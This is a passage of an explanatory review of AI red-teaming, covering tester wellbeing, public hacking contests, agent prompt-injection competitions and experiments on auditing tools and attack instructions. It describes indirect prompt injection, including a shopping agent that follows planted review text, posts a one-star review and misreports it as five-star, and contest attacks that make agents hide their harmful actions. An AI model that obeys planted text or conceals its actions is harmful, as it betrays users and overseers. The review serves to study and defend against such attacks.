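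People who built their own datasets also had to choose what to include and how to categorize it. A researcher in Israel collected social stigmas by asking people and reading papers, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. He used a language model to write prompts on many subjects and added human-written prompts, which he considered more subtle. Four interviewees collected exchanges between people and models. One set 22 risk categories in advance, while another read the conversations first and then sorted them into six categories. Setting categories in advance makes results easier to compare, but it can hide harms that nobody expected.

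Deciding whether an attack had worked was often difficult. It is unclear, for example, whether a model has failed if it answers a request for bomb instructions with useless fiction. One researcher was unsure how to classify prompts about smoking cannabis because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Most interviewees relied on language models or other automatic classifiers, partly because of the volume. One competition had produced more than 2 million chats. Eight interviewees included some human checking, but most had no particular criteria for choosing the checkers.

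Each of these steps left out the user's circumstances. Interviewees seldom had a particular group of users in mind when they wrote or chose prompts, so whoever judged the answers could not consider what an answer would mean to a child or an older person. Most tested single messages, although several knew that a model may refuse a dangerous request and then grant it over a longer conversation that hides the purpose. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. An auditor who relied on such a dataset could easily miss a user who reveals distress gradually, like the one in Microsoft's mental health test.

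### Who takes part and who defines the problem

The people Singh and colleagues interviewed wanted red teams to combine knowledge of AI, knowledge of fields such as medicine, and familiarity with the cultures of a system's users, but they disagreed about how much each mattered. An expert in AI governance complained that companies were using people with no training in testing and asked why anyone should trust the results. A physician who also worked on machine learning had seen models do well on medical licensing questions that bore little resemblance to medical practice, and thought only someone who practised medicine would know where the models failed.

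What testers find depends largely on who writes their instructions. One practitioner objected that making a crowdworker follow the company's idea of harm "erases their own values". Another liked having a list of harms to check but noticed that testers kept returning to it, even when told to look further. How testers are paid also affects the results. In an Anthropic exercise that paid by the task, some crowdworkers saved time by asking for an insulting term for one group after another, changing only the group and the term's first letter.

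Members of the public usually join red-teaming efforts after developers have built the system. They can show that it fails, but they have little say in what it is for or whether anyone should build it.

Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle because they can discourage contractors from reporting safety issues to the company that hired them. Contractors told Singh and colleagues that they often kept quiet about an issue so that they could speak or write about it later without breaching their agreement. Those who did report problems rarely heard what the company had done about them.

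### The strain on testers

A red-teamer may have to think and write like a sex trafficker, then check the model's answer for signs of harm. *AURA* (2024), an interview study of people who handle harmful content for AI companies, found that the better they were at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, cite reports of guilt, nightmares and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among red-teamers.

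Red-teamers may feel distress even when they know their target is a machine. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. The participants still showed physical signs of stress, though less when the learner communicated only by text. This result makes distress among red-teamers plausible, but a short laboratory session can't show how months of red-teaming affect someone.

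Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said staff had to look after their own mental health. The work often fell to people with little authority. One government project set six junior red-teamers against 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A female engineer said her managers had gradually moved testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, after men found it affected their lives outside work. This claim rests largely on her account, and the study included only two women.

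Organisers have tried content warnings, breaks, counselling, and letting testers choose or refuse topics. In their essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Microsoft researchers Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) explain that testers may go without such help because they fear stigma or losing their job, or because performance targets leave no time for it. So even if nobody visits an on-call therapist, some testers may have needed one.

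Anthropic gave a more positive account in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The company had consulted professionals who protect users of online platforms, and their advice included personal "resilience plans" and peer support. It then surveyed workers who reviewed red-team conversations, and most said they enjoyed the task. "Happy to do more of these", one wrote. But reviewing conversations may be easier than inventing attacks, and workers who hoped for more paid work had a reason to sound content.

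Some protections may also make the testing less effective. One tester in *AURA* found it reassuring to send prompts from a prepared list because they weren't the tester's own ideas, but such a list covers only harms that somebody has already imagined. Pendse and colleagues suggest measures that might protect testers without weakening the tests, such as borrowing actors' routines for leaving a role behind. A tester could use a separate computer profile for attacks and talk with colleagues afterwards about how the role felt. Researchers still need to try these ideas from other professions with red-teamers. Automation would reduce exposure, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that it could also divert attention and money from the people who remain. Somebody also has to label disturbing examples to train the automated tools.

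### Checking these accounts against company reports

Microsoft's red team recommends mental health support for testers, while most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal support. Both accounts could be accurate, since they concern different employers and a recommendation does not show how many people received help. Microsoft also describes a simple handover in which the red team finds a problem and the product team fixes it. The weather case shows what can happen when the product team has no fix, but it is not evidence that Microsoft's managers have ever silenced a tester.

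Few researchers have studied the largest AI developers from the inside. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, calls for studies of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because findings from older kinds of AI work may not apply there. Time pressure, at least, does not seem unique to China, since *PersonaTeaming* (2026) also describes industry red-teaming as competing for time within product release cycles.

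Some companies make people formally responsible for what happens to a red-team finding. One study in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* included four practitioners who worked at or with the same e-commerce platform. One was in charge of red-teaming protocols and reported to the company's leaders, and another classified the severity of failures. Their job descriptions don't show how often leaders accept a delay or pay for a repair. An auditor could find out by tracing a sample of findings from the red team's log to the decisions made about them, then interviewing the tester and the product manager separately. Contractors would need a written release from their confidentiality agreements before they could answer freely.

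## Public competitions to break AI systems

In a public competition, outsiders attack AI systems from several developers and win prizes for succeeding. The organiser recruits entrants openly, lists the harmful behaviours they should try to make the systems produce, and supplies test copies so that nobody attacks a product in use. It also sets a deadline, whereas a company's red-teamers may have to stop when a manager tells them to. The organiser decides which successes count and how much of the data to release.

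### The DEF CON contests

In August 2023, leading AI companies let the public attack their language models at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Mislove (2023) called the exercise the first public event of its kind in a White House post, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*. Entrants tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, on a platform built by Scale AI. The organisers reported 2,244 participants and over 165,000 messages in *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, published on Business Wire.

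In the Generative AI Red Team Challenge at DEF CON 31, each entrant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, and winners received a graphics card (*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*). The tasks covered false information, privacy and harm to society, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Entrants attacked the AI systems with ordinary words instead of code. One community college student came to DEF CON specifically for the contest (Michigan Public, 2023).

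The time limit left little room for long conversations. Participants sent an average of about 74 messages each, or one every 40 seconds if everyone had a single session. Someone who tried all 21 tasks at that pace could send only three or four messages for each.

According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, the organisers did not claim in their later report on the results to have settled how common such failures are. But Singh and colleagues see public events as a way to make people more aware of how generative AI can fail and to bring a community's own concerns into testing.

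The 2024 contest at DEF CON was closer to an audit. Entrants tested OLMo, an openly available language model, against documentation that the organisers had deliberately filled with claims the model could not meet. They had to write a "flaw report" on behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. Documenting a flaw takes more work than finding a single bad answer, but it gives the developer more to act on. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the event as less flashy and more procedural than the first. In two days, 495 people produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 prize fund, according to *To Err is AI* (2024).

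The choice of entrants also affects which harms a contest can reveal. Singapore's government held a challenge on cultural and linguistic harms in November 2024 because most red-teaming efforts had a Western focus, according to the event report, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2024).

### Why an agent is a different target

When someone gets a chatbot to write something harmful, the attacker is the first to read it. An agent can also send emails, change files or spend money, and it often holds data belonging to someone else. An attacker can therefore harm a user without talking to the agent, by hiding instructions in text the agent reads, such as the email in Microsoft's example, a web page, a product review or a comment in computer code. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation.

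An indirect attack begins with an ordinary request from a user. To carry it out, the agent fetches material that contains the attacker's text. If the agent treats that text as an instruction, it may use one of its tools to do what the attacker wants. It then reports back to the user, who may see nothing wrong.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping assistant asked to post a five-star review. The assistant reads the existing reviews, one of which contains planted instructions. It then posts a one-star review and tells the user that the five-star review is up. The agent's record of its actions would reveal the switch, but such records can be too long and complex for users to check.

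### The two agent competitions

The security company Gray Swan ran a large public competition to break AI agents from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The competition's sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Dziemian and colleagues describe a second Gray Swan competition with a narrower task.

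| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, including 4 in an uncounted pilot |
| Length | about a month | three weeks |
| Prize fund | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attacks allowed | direct and indirect | indirect only |

In the 2025 competition, each scenario gave an agent a job, simulated tools and rules to follow. One agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and entrants had to obtain the records of someone other than the current user. Another sold insulin under a legal price limit of $35 a vial, and entrants had to make it charge at least $350. Other scenarios involved prohibited content, such as malicious code. Gray Swan hid the models' names and released new scenarios in four weekly waves.

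An AI judge scored each submission quickly, and entrants could appeal to human experts from the UK institute. The US AI Safety Institute joined as a co-judge shortly before the competition ended, as Gray Swan (2025) announced on 2 April. Appeals could correct wrong rejections, but entrants had little reason to challenge wrongly accepted attacks, so the total may include more false successes than missed ones. Zou and colleagues later used a stricter judge to filter attacks for a benchmark.

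Entrants succeeded against every model on every type of behaviour. The average success rate was 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was wider for prohibited actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. This suggests that planted instructions are especially dangerous for agents, but the contest wasn't a controlled comparison, because entrants chose what to attack and the scenarios for direct and indirect attacks were not always the same.

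The second competition also required the attack to stay hidden, so the agent had to take the harmful action and then give a reply that did not reveal it. In most scenarios a program checked the action, for instance by comparing the agent's tool call with the forbidden one. A judge model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and every score had to be at least 7. Dziemian and colleagues based that threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not test it on the new data.

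Checking an agent's actions with a program avoids many disputes over what counts as harmful text. The program checks whether the agent marked an important email as read, regardless of how the agent describes its work. The judge model received the conversation without the attacker's text, which should make it harder for an attack to manipulate the judge.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures leave out attempts in which the agent took the harmful action but revealed it in its reply, even though a user whose private file has been sent away is still harmed if they learn of it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only about 24% of harmful actions also passed the check on the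 reply, so its 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

### Whether attacks carry over between models

Attacks that work on several developers' models are more dangerous than attacks that work on only one, because a criminal can use them without knowing which model an agent runs on. Zou and colleagues took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. They found that attacks that had worked on the more resistant models were the most likely to work on other models too. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses.

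They then built a benchmark of 4,700 successful attacks and ran it on 19 models, including two that were not in the contest. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in nearly all scenarios. The benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model, so these figures show how often an attacker with a good collection of attacks could succeed. A beginner would succeed less often.

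Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model and one of the easier targets, worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that an attack which beats a resistant model exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions.

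Another explanation is that some scenarios were easier than others. Entrants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, and attacks in those scenarios might have done well against any model. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would help separate the two explanations. The sample of 44 is also small, and attacks sometimes failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

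Still, easy scenarios do not readily explain why 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one entrant, worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. The attacks presented the agent's task as a simulation that the planted text controlled. Training a model to recognise this wording might stop these attacks, but the authors also recommend limiting what an agent can do and separating untrusted material from its instructions.

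More capable models were not reliably harder to break in either contest. In the second, attacks succeeded slightly less often against models that scored higher on a test of difficult science questions, but there were so few models that this could easily have been chance. Resistance depended more on the model's developer and training. All the models in the main contests date from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings are a poor guide to current products. When the researchers reran the collected attacks on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, 16% worked, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

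### What the totals mean

Comparing success rates between contests requires knowing whether they are calculated per attempt, per session or per submission. Dividing successes by attempts gives about 3.4% for the first agent contest and 3.2% for the second. For the first, Zou and colleagues report an average rate of 12.7% over user sessions. A person can make several attempts in one session, which may explain the difference. In the second contest, entrants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted only 67,634 of their attempts, and 12.8% of those submissions succeeded.

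Many successes may also exploit the same weakness. The second contest removed exact duplicates for each model and scenario, but an attack that differed by a single character counted as new. The 2025 contest gave prizes for the number of successes, for speed, and for being first to break a target. Prizes for quantity can encourage entrants to reuse a method that works, while prizes for being first can encourage them to try unbroken targets. Neither requires an attack to be likely in real life. Instructions also influence where entrants look for weaknesses. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this effect in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* by reusing contest instructions.

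In the second contest, the 50 most active entrants made about 88% of the attempts, or roughly 4,800 each, while the other 414 averaged about 79. The results therefore depend heavily on what those 50 people knew and which targets they chose. Dziemian and colleagues respond that most models faced between 130 and 160 entrants, and that models with more attackers did not have clearly higher attack success rates. But the entrants who attacked one model may have been more skilled or persistent than those who attacked another. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5, the harder target, about 12,000, which is consistent with some entrants moving on from Opus 4.5.

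The authors call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to an attack in a single turn. Attackers did have advantages, since they could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, and the organisers asked for developers' separate protective filters to be turned off. But the rates were also lowered because attackers could not adapt over several turns and beginners' failed experiments counted in the average. A skilled criminal with a tested method could succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

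How often users come to harm depends on how often agents encounter attacks and how often those attacks succeed. The contests provide an estimate only of the success rate, so even an accurate estimate would not show how often users are harmed. Suppose an email agent reads 100 messages a day and one message in 10,000 contains an attack. The agent meets an attack every 100 days on average. At a success rate of 0.5%, one user would expect a successful attack about once in 55 years, but a company with a million such users would expect 50 a day, or 850 a day at a success rate of 8.5%.

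### What contests add and what they miss

Contests attract far more attackers than most companies could employ on their red teams. They also test rival developers' models on the same tasks, a comparison that company reports rarely include. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the renamed US institute, calls them a unique way to assess security under attack. Contests are also cheap. The second one's prize fund works out at less than $5 per successful attack, excluding staff and computing costs. The first included some unreleased models, so a developer could learn of a weakness before launch.

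However, contests are not fully independent of the companies they test. Anthropic proposed the second one and advised on its design, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. Hiding the models' names made it harder for entrants to favour a company but could not remove a bias in the choice of scenarios. Outsiders also have limited ways to check the results. The organisers published their testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model, but they gave the full data only to the UK and US institutes. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. These restrictions keep effective attacks away from criminals, but they also prevent auditors without special access from rescoring the successful attacks.

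Organisers have tried to keep up with new models and make the tests more realistic. The indirect-injection contest continued through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A later three-week contest offered prizes for attacks on production agent harnesses, the prompts, tools, memory and control code that surround a model in a real product. It therefore covered parts of the system that a test of the model alone would miss.

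Contests leave out people who intend no attack. Entrants facing the medical clerk agent tried to steal another patient's records, but a real patient might ask about their own prescription and misunderstand a reply that breaks none of the agent's rules. Entrants win prizes for getting agents to break rules, so they have no reason to look for this failure. Finding it requires studies of ordinary conversation.

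## Experiments on auditors, their AI assistants and their instructions

Contest entrants choose their own targets and methods, so we can't tell from the results why one entrant succeeded more often than another. An experiment can separate causes by changing one part of the work and holding the rest constant. Park and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University, eBay and other institutions, had the same people audit a shopping assistant with and without help from AI agents. In a 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues gave an automated attacker 45 versions of its red-teaming instructions and compared the results.

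### Earlier tools for user-led audits

The system that Park and colleagues tested builds on tools that help ordinary users look for failures experts overlook. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes an early one, Search Atlas, which let users compare Google results side by side. The paper also reports a wide gap between academic work on such audits and what companies did. With another tool, IndieLabel, a user labels a small sample of a model's outputs, and the tool predicts how that user would label the rest. This method suits a system that sorts text into categories, but a generative model has no fixed set of outputs to label.

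*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for auditing image generators. The researchers first watched 11 people search for harmful bias in Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. One participant asked for "An African man and his car", then changed the prompt to place the man in the United States and later in Africa, to check a suspicion about how the model paired people with objects. Participants noticed more when they tested places, jobs and hobbies they knew, but most did this only after the researchers told them to.

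WeAudit shows images side by side, displays other auditors' findings, and turns each finding into a structured report that others can discuss and check. Forty-five people used it over three weeks. Ten industry practitioners then reviewed the results and thought they could act on such reports, though their opinions in interviews are weaker evidence than a model repaired using the reports would be. Park and colleagues kept much of WeAudit's sequence of tasks, but where WeAudit's users get ideas from one another, they had AI agents provide that support.

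### How the work is divided

Park and colleagues' workflow sorts audit tasks by how much an agent may do. The agent does automated tasks without anyone reviewing each output. In assisted tasks, it makes a proposal and a person decides. Only people do reserved tasks. They refined this division over four months, in 15 meetings with three practitioners who had audited AI for online retail.

| Task | Type | Who does what |
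|---|---|---|
| Choosing a probe | assisted | The Scenario Generator suggests probes; the auditor uses, edits or ignores them |
| Reading the reply and deciding what to do next | reserved | The auditor works alone |
| Spotting failures | assisted | The Detector flags possible failures; the auditor confirms or dismisses them |
| Writing the report | assisted | The Report Generator writes a draft; the auditor edits and submits it |
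| Combining reports | automated | The Synthesizer groups them |
| Deciding which failures matter | reserved | A practitioner at the company works alone |

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a shopping assistant gives unsafe health advice. She describes a shopper with little money and a sick mother, then chooses supplements as the product and safety as the type of failure to look for. The Scenario Generator returns three possible messages, each with a one-sentence reason and a named strategy, such as claiming false credentials, building an untrue claim into a question or applying emotional pressure. She picks the message that asks what the mother could take instead of her medication, edits it and sends it.

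The assistant recommends a herbal product and adds that it helps manage blood sugar. The auditor decides whether to press further. When she ends the conversation, the Detector analyzes all of it and flags an unverified medical benefit as a safety failure, noting where it occurred and how serious the risk is. She can confirm or dismiss the flag. The Report Generator then drafts three or four sentences on what happened and what the assistant should have done. She can change the wording, failure type, severity or verdict before she submits the report.

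The Synthesizer adds the auditor's report to a dashboard that groups audits by strategy, failure type and product category. A practitioner can open a group, read the conversations and see how many similar attacks failed. Where the auditor and the Detector disagreed, the dashboard shows both assessments.

All four agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the shopping assistant also ran on Gemini 2.5. This is a weakness, because a model that makes a false claim about a supplement may also miss that error when it acts as the Detector. The assistant was built for the study, with a short instruction to be helpful and prioritise customer satisfaction, so its failure rate doesn't describe any real retailer's product.

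### What changed when students had help

In February 2026, 71 students from one university course tried to find as many failures in this assistant as they could. Each worked for 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them, and about half started with the agents. Most had no red-teaming experience. Comparing each student's two sessions removes differences in talent between groups. However, students who started with the agents could reuse ideas from them in the unaided session, which would make the agents' effect look smaller.

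The average attack success rate per student was 4.0% without the agents and 14.2% with them. Across all probes, 11 of 248 succeeded without the agents (4.4%) and 51 of 310 with them (16.5%). Nine students recorded at least one success without the agents, and 32 did with them. Students spent a total of 14.2 hours in each condition, which works out to about 77 minutes per recorded success without the agents and about 17 minutes with them.

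Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35 had no success with or without them. The sessions were too short to show whether the agents could help those 35. At the average success rates, a student who sent three probes in each session would have about a 56% chance of having no success in either.

With the agents' help, students also used more attack strategies (an average of 3.3 each, up from 2.5) and covered more product categories (3.1, up from 2.5). The number of failure types barely changed. Much of the extra breadth may have come from working faster, because students also sent 25% more probes with the agents, roughly in proportion to the increase in strategies and products.

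Without help, the 71 students together tried every strategy on the researchers' list, but only two claimed false credentials and only two tried to extract private information. With the agents, each strategy was tried by at least four students, and the number who tried a typical strategy rose from 10 to about 21. In a team of five such students, the chance that at least one would try a typical strategy would be just over half without the agents and more than four in five with them. The gain in coverage could therefore matter more to a small team than to a large crowd.

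### Suggestions that help and suggestions that narrow

Using the Scenario Generator was optional. Twenty-one students ignored it, 33 used only its suggestions, and 17 combined its suggestions with their own probes. Twenty-four said it helped them consider attacks they might not have thought of, while ten thought their own prompts were more creative or effective.

Six students described anchoring, in which an early suggestion makes later ideas more like it. One used several of the agent's suggestions and then began writing prompts in "a similar style". Another found the suggestions useful when they had no ideas of their own, but much less useful when they already had a clear idea.

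In the assisted session, suggested probes succeeded 19.1% of the time and probes that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The self-written probes in that session succeeded about three times as often as those students wrote in the unaided session. Students may have learned from the suggestions, or they may have become more willing to call a reply a failure because the Detector also commented on replies to self-written probes.

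Anchoring is a particular problem for an audit that recruits many people for their different experiences. If they all start from the same generator's ideas, each additional person contributes fewer new ones. Deng and colleagues found that users needed encouragement to draw on their own lives, and a ready-made probe gives them less reason to try. Park and colleagues suggest that systems could point auditors to neglected strategies while still letting them follow their own ideas. The study's 12-minute sessions were too short to show whether using such a tool for months would make auditors more alike.

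### Why 275 flags became 51 successes

The Detector flagged a failure on 275 of the 310 assisted probes (89%), but the study counted only 51 of them all as successful attacks. At least 224 of the flags were therefore on attacks that the study counted as unsuccessful.

A flag was the Detector's opinion, but a success was meant to reflect the student's. Park and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, read each student's reflections and final report. They told it to extract the student's verdict and not to judge the shopping assistant's reply.

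The Detector probably flagged too much. One student said it "wanted to over report", and another said it flagged safe conversations over trivial issues. If the 51 successes were the only real failures, at most 19% of its flags were correct. The true figure may be higher, because the students were beginners who could have missed real failures, and no independent expert checked the conversations.

Students nevertheless entered the same failure type as the Detector on 264 of the 275 flagged probes (96%). This agreement is weaker support for the Detector than it looks, because at least 213 of the matching labels belonged to attacks that counted as unsuccessful. A student could apparently label a probe "safety" and still conclude that the assistant had handled it well.

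One explanation is that the label described the subject of the attack, not a fault in the reply. The severity ratings support this, because some students seem to have rated how dangerous the topic was. They rated 133 assisted probes as high or critical, although only 51 succeeded, and gave 35 probes those ratings without any agents, although only 11 succeeded. It is easy to agree that a question about medication concerns safety, but that agreement doesn't show that the Detector judged the answer correctly.

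Students also showed signs of deference, accepting the agents' judgments without properly checking them. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. The share of probes they rated high or critical tripled, from 14% to 43%. The typical report grew from 16 words to 52, but one student admitted not spending "much time actually thinking about it". Students had under three minutes per probe, including the report, and mistakes in a classroom exercise had no consequences. Professional auditors might check more carefully, though they also work to deadlines.

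Still, students did not simply adopt the Detector's verdicts, or the study would have counted far more than 51 successes. They may have deferred on labels and wording but judged for themselves whether the attack worked. This is uncertain, because GPT-5.2 often extracted the "human" verdict from a report that another model had written. Students also submitted only 160 reports for 310 assisted probes, and Park and colleagues do not explain how they matched the two.

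The rise from 4.0% to 14.2% could therefore reflect better attacks, better detection of failures, or a greater readiness to report them. For example, if the assistant failed on 14% of probes in both sessions, and students recognised three in ten failures unaided but all of them with the Detector, the recorded rates would be about 4% and 14% even though the attacks were equally good. Better detection would still help an auditor, but if students were accepting false flags, the extra reported successes would only waste the developer's time.

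Park and colleagues recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help. Two further tests would help separate accuracy from deference. Researchers could run the Detector on the 248 unaided probes and compare its labels with those of students who had never seen the Detector's labels. They could also insert flags they know are wrong and count how many auditors dismiss them.

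### What practitioners need before acting

Four practitioners who worked at or with one e-commerce platform then spent about an hour each with the system. They tried an attack or two, read records from the student study, and used the dashboard to decide what they would investigate. All four wanted to start with how often attacks succeeded, where they succeeded, and how severe the failures were.

After that, their priorities differed. A risk lead put severity before frequency. A compliance lead looked for privacy, fairness and policy failures, which her team would escalate even if they were rare. A programme manager started with the most common failure and asked whether the model or a missing filter had caused it, since that would determine what to fix. A researcher wanted to know who had taken part in the audit and what the broad "safety" label covered. The study included only four people,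 all connected to one company, so it can't show which of these priorities is typical.

The compliance lead also asked whether she could replay a successful attack after a fix. She would need the whole conversation, the settings and the version of the assistant that failed. One replay is rarely enough to show that the fix worked, because a model's answers vary. Without any fix, an attack that works 30% of the time will fail on a single replay 70% of the time, but it will fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time.

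The practitioners wanted to test the auditing agents too. "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents," the programme manager said. She and her colleagues asked when the attack strategies were last updated and whether they reflected current jailbreaks. The researcher worried that generated prompts "converge upon averages". If the number of failures falls between two audits, the shopping assistant may have improved, the Detector may have changed, or the Scenario Generator may be outdated. Auditors could check whether the Detector's judgements have changed by running both versions on a fixed set of conversations that people have already judged.

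### How much instructions differ

Whether people or agents do the attacking, somebody has to tell them what to look for. Feffer and colleagues suspected that the wording would produce a framing effect, a term from psychology for the way people respond differently to the same problem when its presentation changes. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated, and found that instructions varied in thirteen ways. These concern:

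- the text, including its length, how narrowly it names a risk, and whether it gives examples or defines harm
- the attackers' expertise, role and incentives
- the working conditions, including the target and how attackers reach it, the rules of conduct, the limits on time or attempts, and whether attackers work at the same time
- the results, including how somebody judges them and what format they must take

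Red-teaming instructions range from a single line to more than 500 words, and exercises last from half an hour to two weeks. Anthropic once simply asked crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", while other organisers name one field, such as medicine, or list categories of harm and define each one. Two teams testing the same system for the same kind of harm might therefore receive almost entirely different instructions.

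Instructions often forbid human attackers from doing certain things, such as deleting data, but assure agents that no legal or ethical limits apply to them, to stop them from refusing the work. An automated attacker may also get a score after each attempt and use it to improve the next one, whereas organisers usually judge people's attempts afterwards. Many published reports leave out the instructions, so readers can't tell which of these differences affected the results.

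### Testing 45 sets of instructions

To measure the effect of wording, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human attackers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) and at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same model then followed each version to write 100 attack prompts. The prompts rarely worked as first written, so an automated method called PAIR revised them in response to the target's answers.

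The researchers used each set of 100 attacks on five open-weight models, making 22,500 attacks in all. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. Technical failures reduced the usable total to 20,812.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad, intermediate or narrow description of harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long text | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
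| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without definitions of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The overall figures for specificity combine patterns that differ by type of harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell slightly as the instructions became narrower, from 14.6% to 12.5%. For autonomy, it fell from 19.2% to 15.3%, mostly at the narrowest level. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the intermediate level, then rose to 22.7% at the narrowest.

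Making the instructions narrower also changed the harm itself. For physical harm, the three levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and loss of life with a request for instructions to make ricin, a poison. Models tend to refuse such requests, so a low success rate may be due to the choice of ricin rather than the narrower wording. For autonomy, the intermediate level was the misuse of copyright, trademarks and patents, and the narrowest added a request for a long passage from a novel. The experiment used only one narrow example for each kind of harm, so it can't separate the effect of specificity from the effect of the example chosen.

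Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions let the attacker use its existing knowledge, while long ones provide enough material for a convincing pretext. Medium-length instructions may restrict the attacker without helping it enough. They also suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a definition of harm may prompt a refusal. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

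### What five templates can separate

The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail. They did not add or remove examples and definitions, so each rewritten version had them only if the original text, one of five templates, did.

| Source of the template | Words | Examples | Definitions | Original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 169 | yes | no | make a chatbot behave badly |
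| Meta | 138 | no | yes | get a chatbot to use offensive language |
| KAIST, a Korean university | 73 | no | no | find stereotypes in a chatbot's answers |
| Gray Swan | 159 | no | no | break into computer systems |
| UK AI Security Institute | 373 | yes | yes | make AI agents break their rules |

The estimated effect of examples therefore comes from comparing two templates with three others that also differ in many other ways. Gray Swan's text was written for professionals attacking computer systems, and the version rewritten for self-harm still told the attacker that it could restart machines. KAIST's text referred to a card of suggested strategies that the original participants received, but the automated attacker saw only the card's name in brackets. These templates might have done badly for reasons unrelated to their lack of examples.

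The finding on definitions has a similar problem. Meta's text included instructions to avoid openly offensive words and keep messages to 30 words, and the rewritten versions kept similar rules. Some of the resulting prompts were barely attacks. Before PAIR revised it, one was just a request for motivation from someone feeling down. The length limit could have weakened the attacks more than the definitions did.

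Running thousands of attacks doesn't make up for having only five templates. There are ten ways to pick two templates out of five, so even if the two with examples had beaten all three without, that ranking would occur by chance one time in ten. The same limit applies to definitions. Length varied somewhat within each template, but the shortest and longest originals also differed in purpose, rules and content.

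In a second experiment, Feffer and colleagues replaced the attacker with a stronger proprietary model. The effects of specificity and length remained clear, but those of examples and definitions no longer passed the main significance test (*p* = 0.083 and 0.182). Both became highly significant when the researchers stopped allowing for other differences between templates, which they did because examples and definitions overlap so much with the choice of template. Without that allowance, the analysis counts many attacks from the same template as separate evidence about examples. The more cautious reading is that instructions affect results, but that this experiment can't show how much examples or definitions contribute.

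The researchers also concluded that choosing which harm to look for matters nearly as much as choosing which model to attack. Among the five open-weight models, a typical change of target model altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.31, compared with 1.24 for a change in the kind of harm. But those five models were similarly easy to attack, and when the researchers added a much better protected proprietary model, the factor for target models rose to about 5.7.

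### Whether the results apply to people

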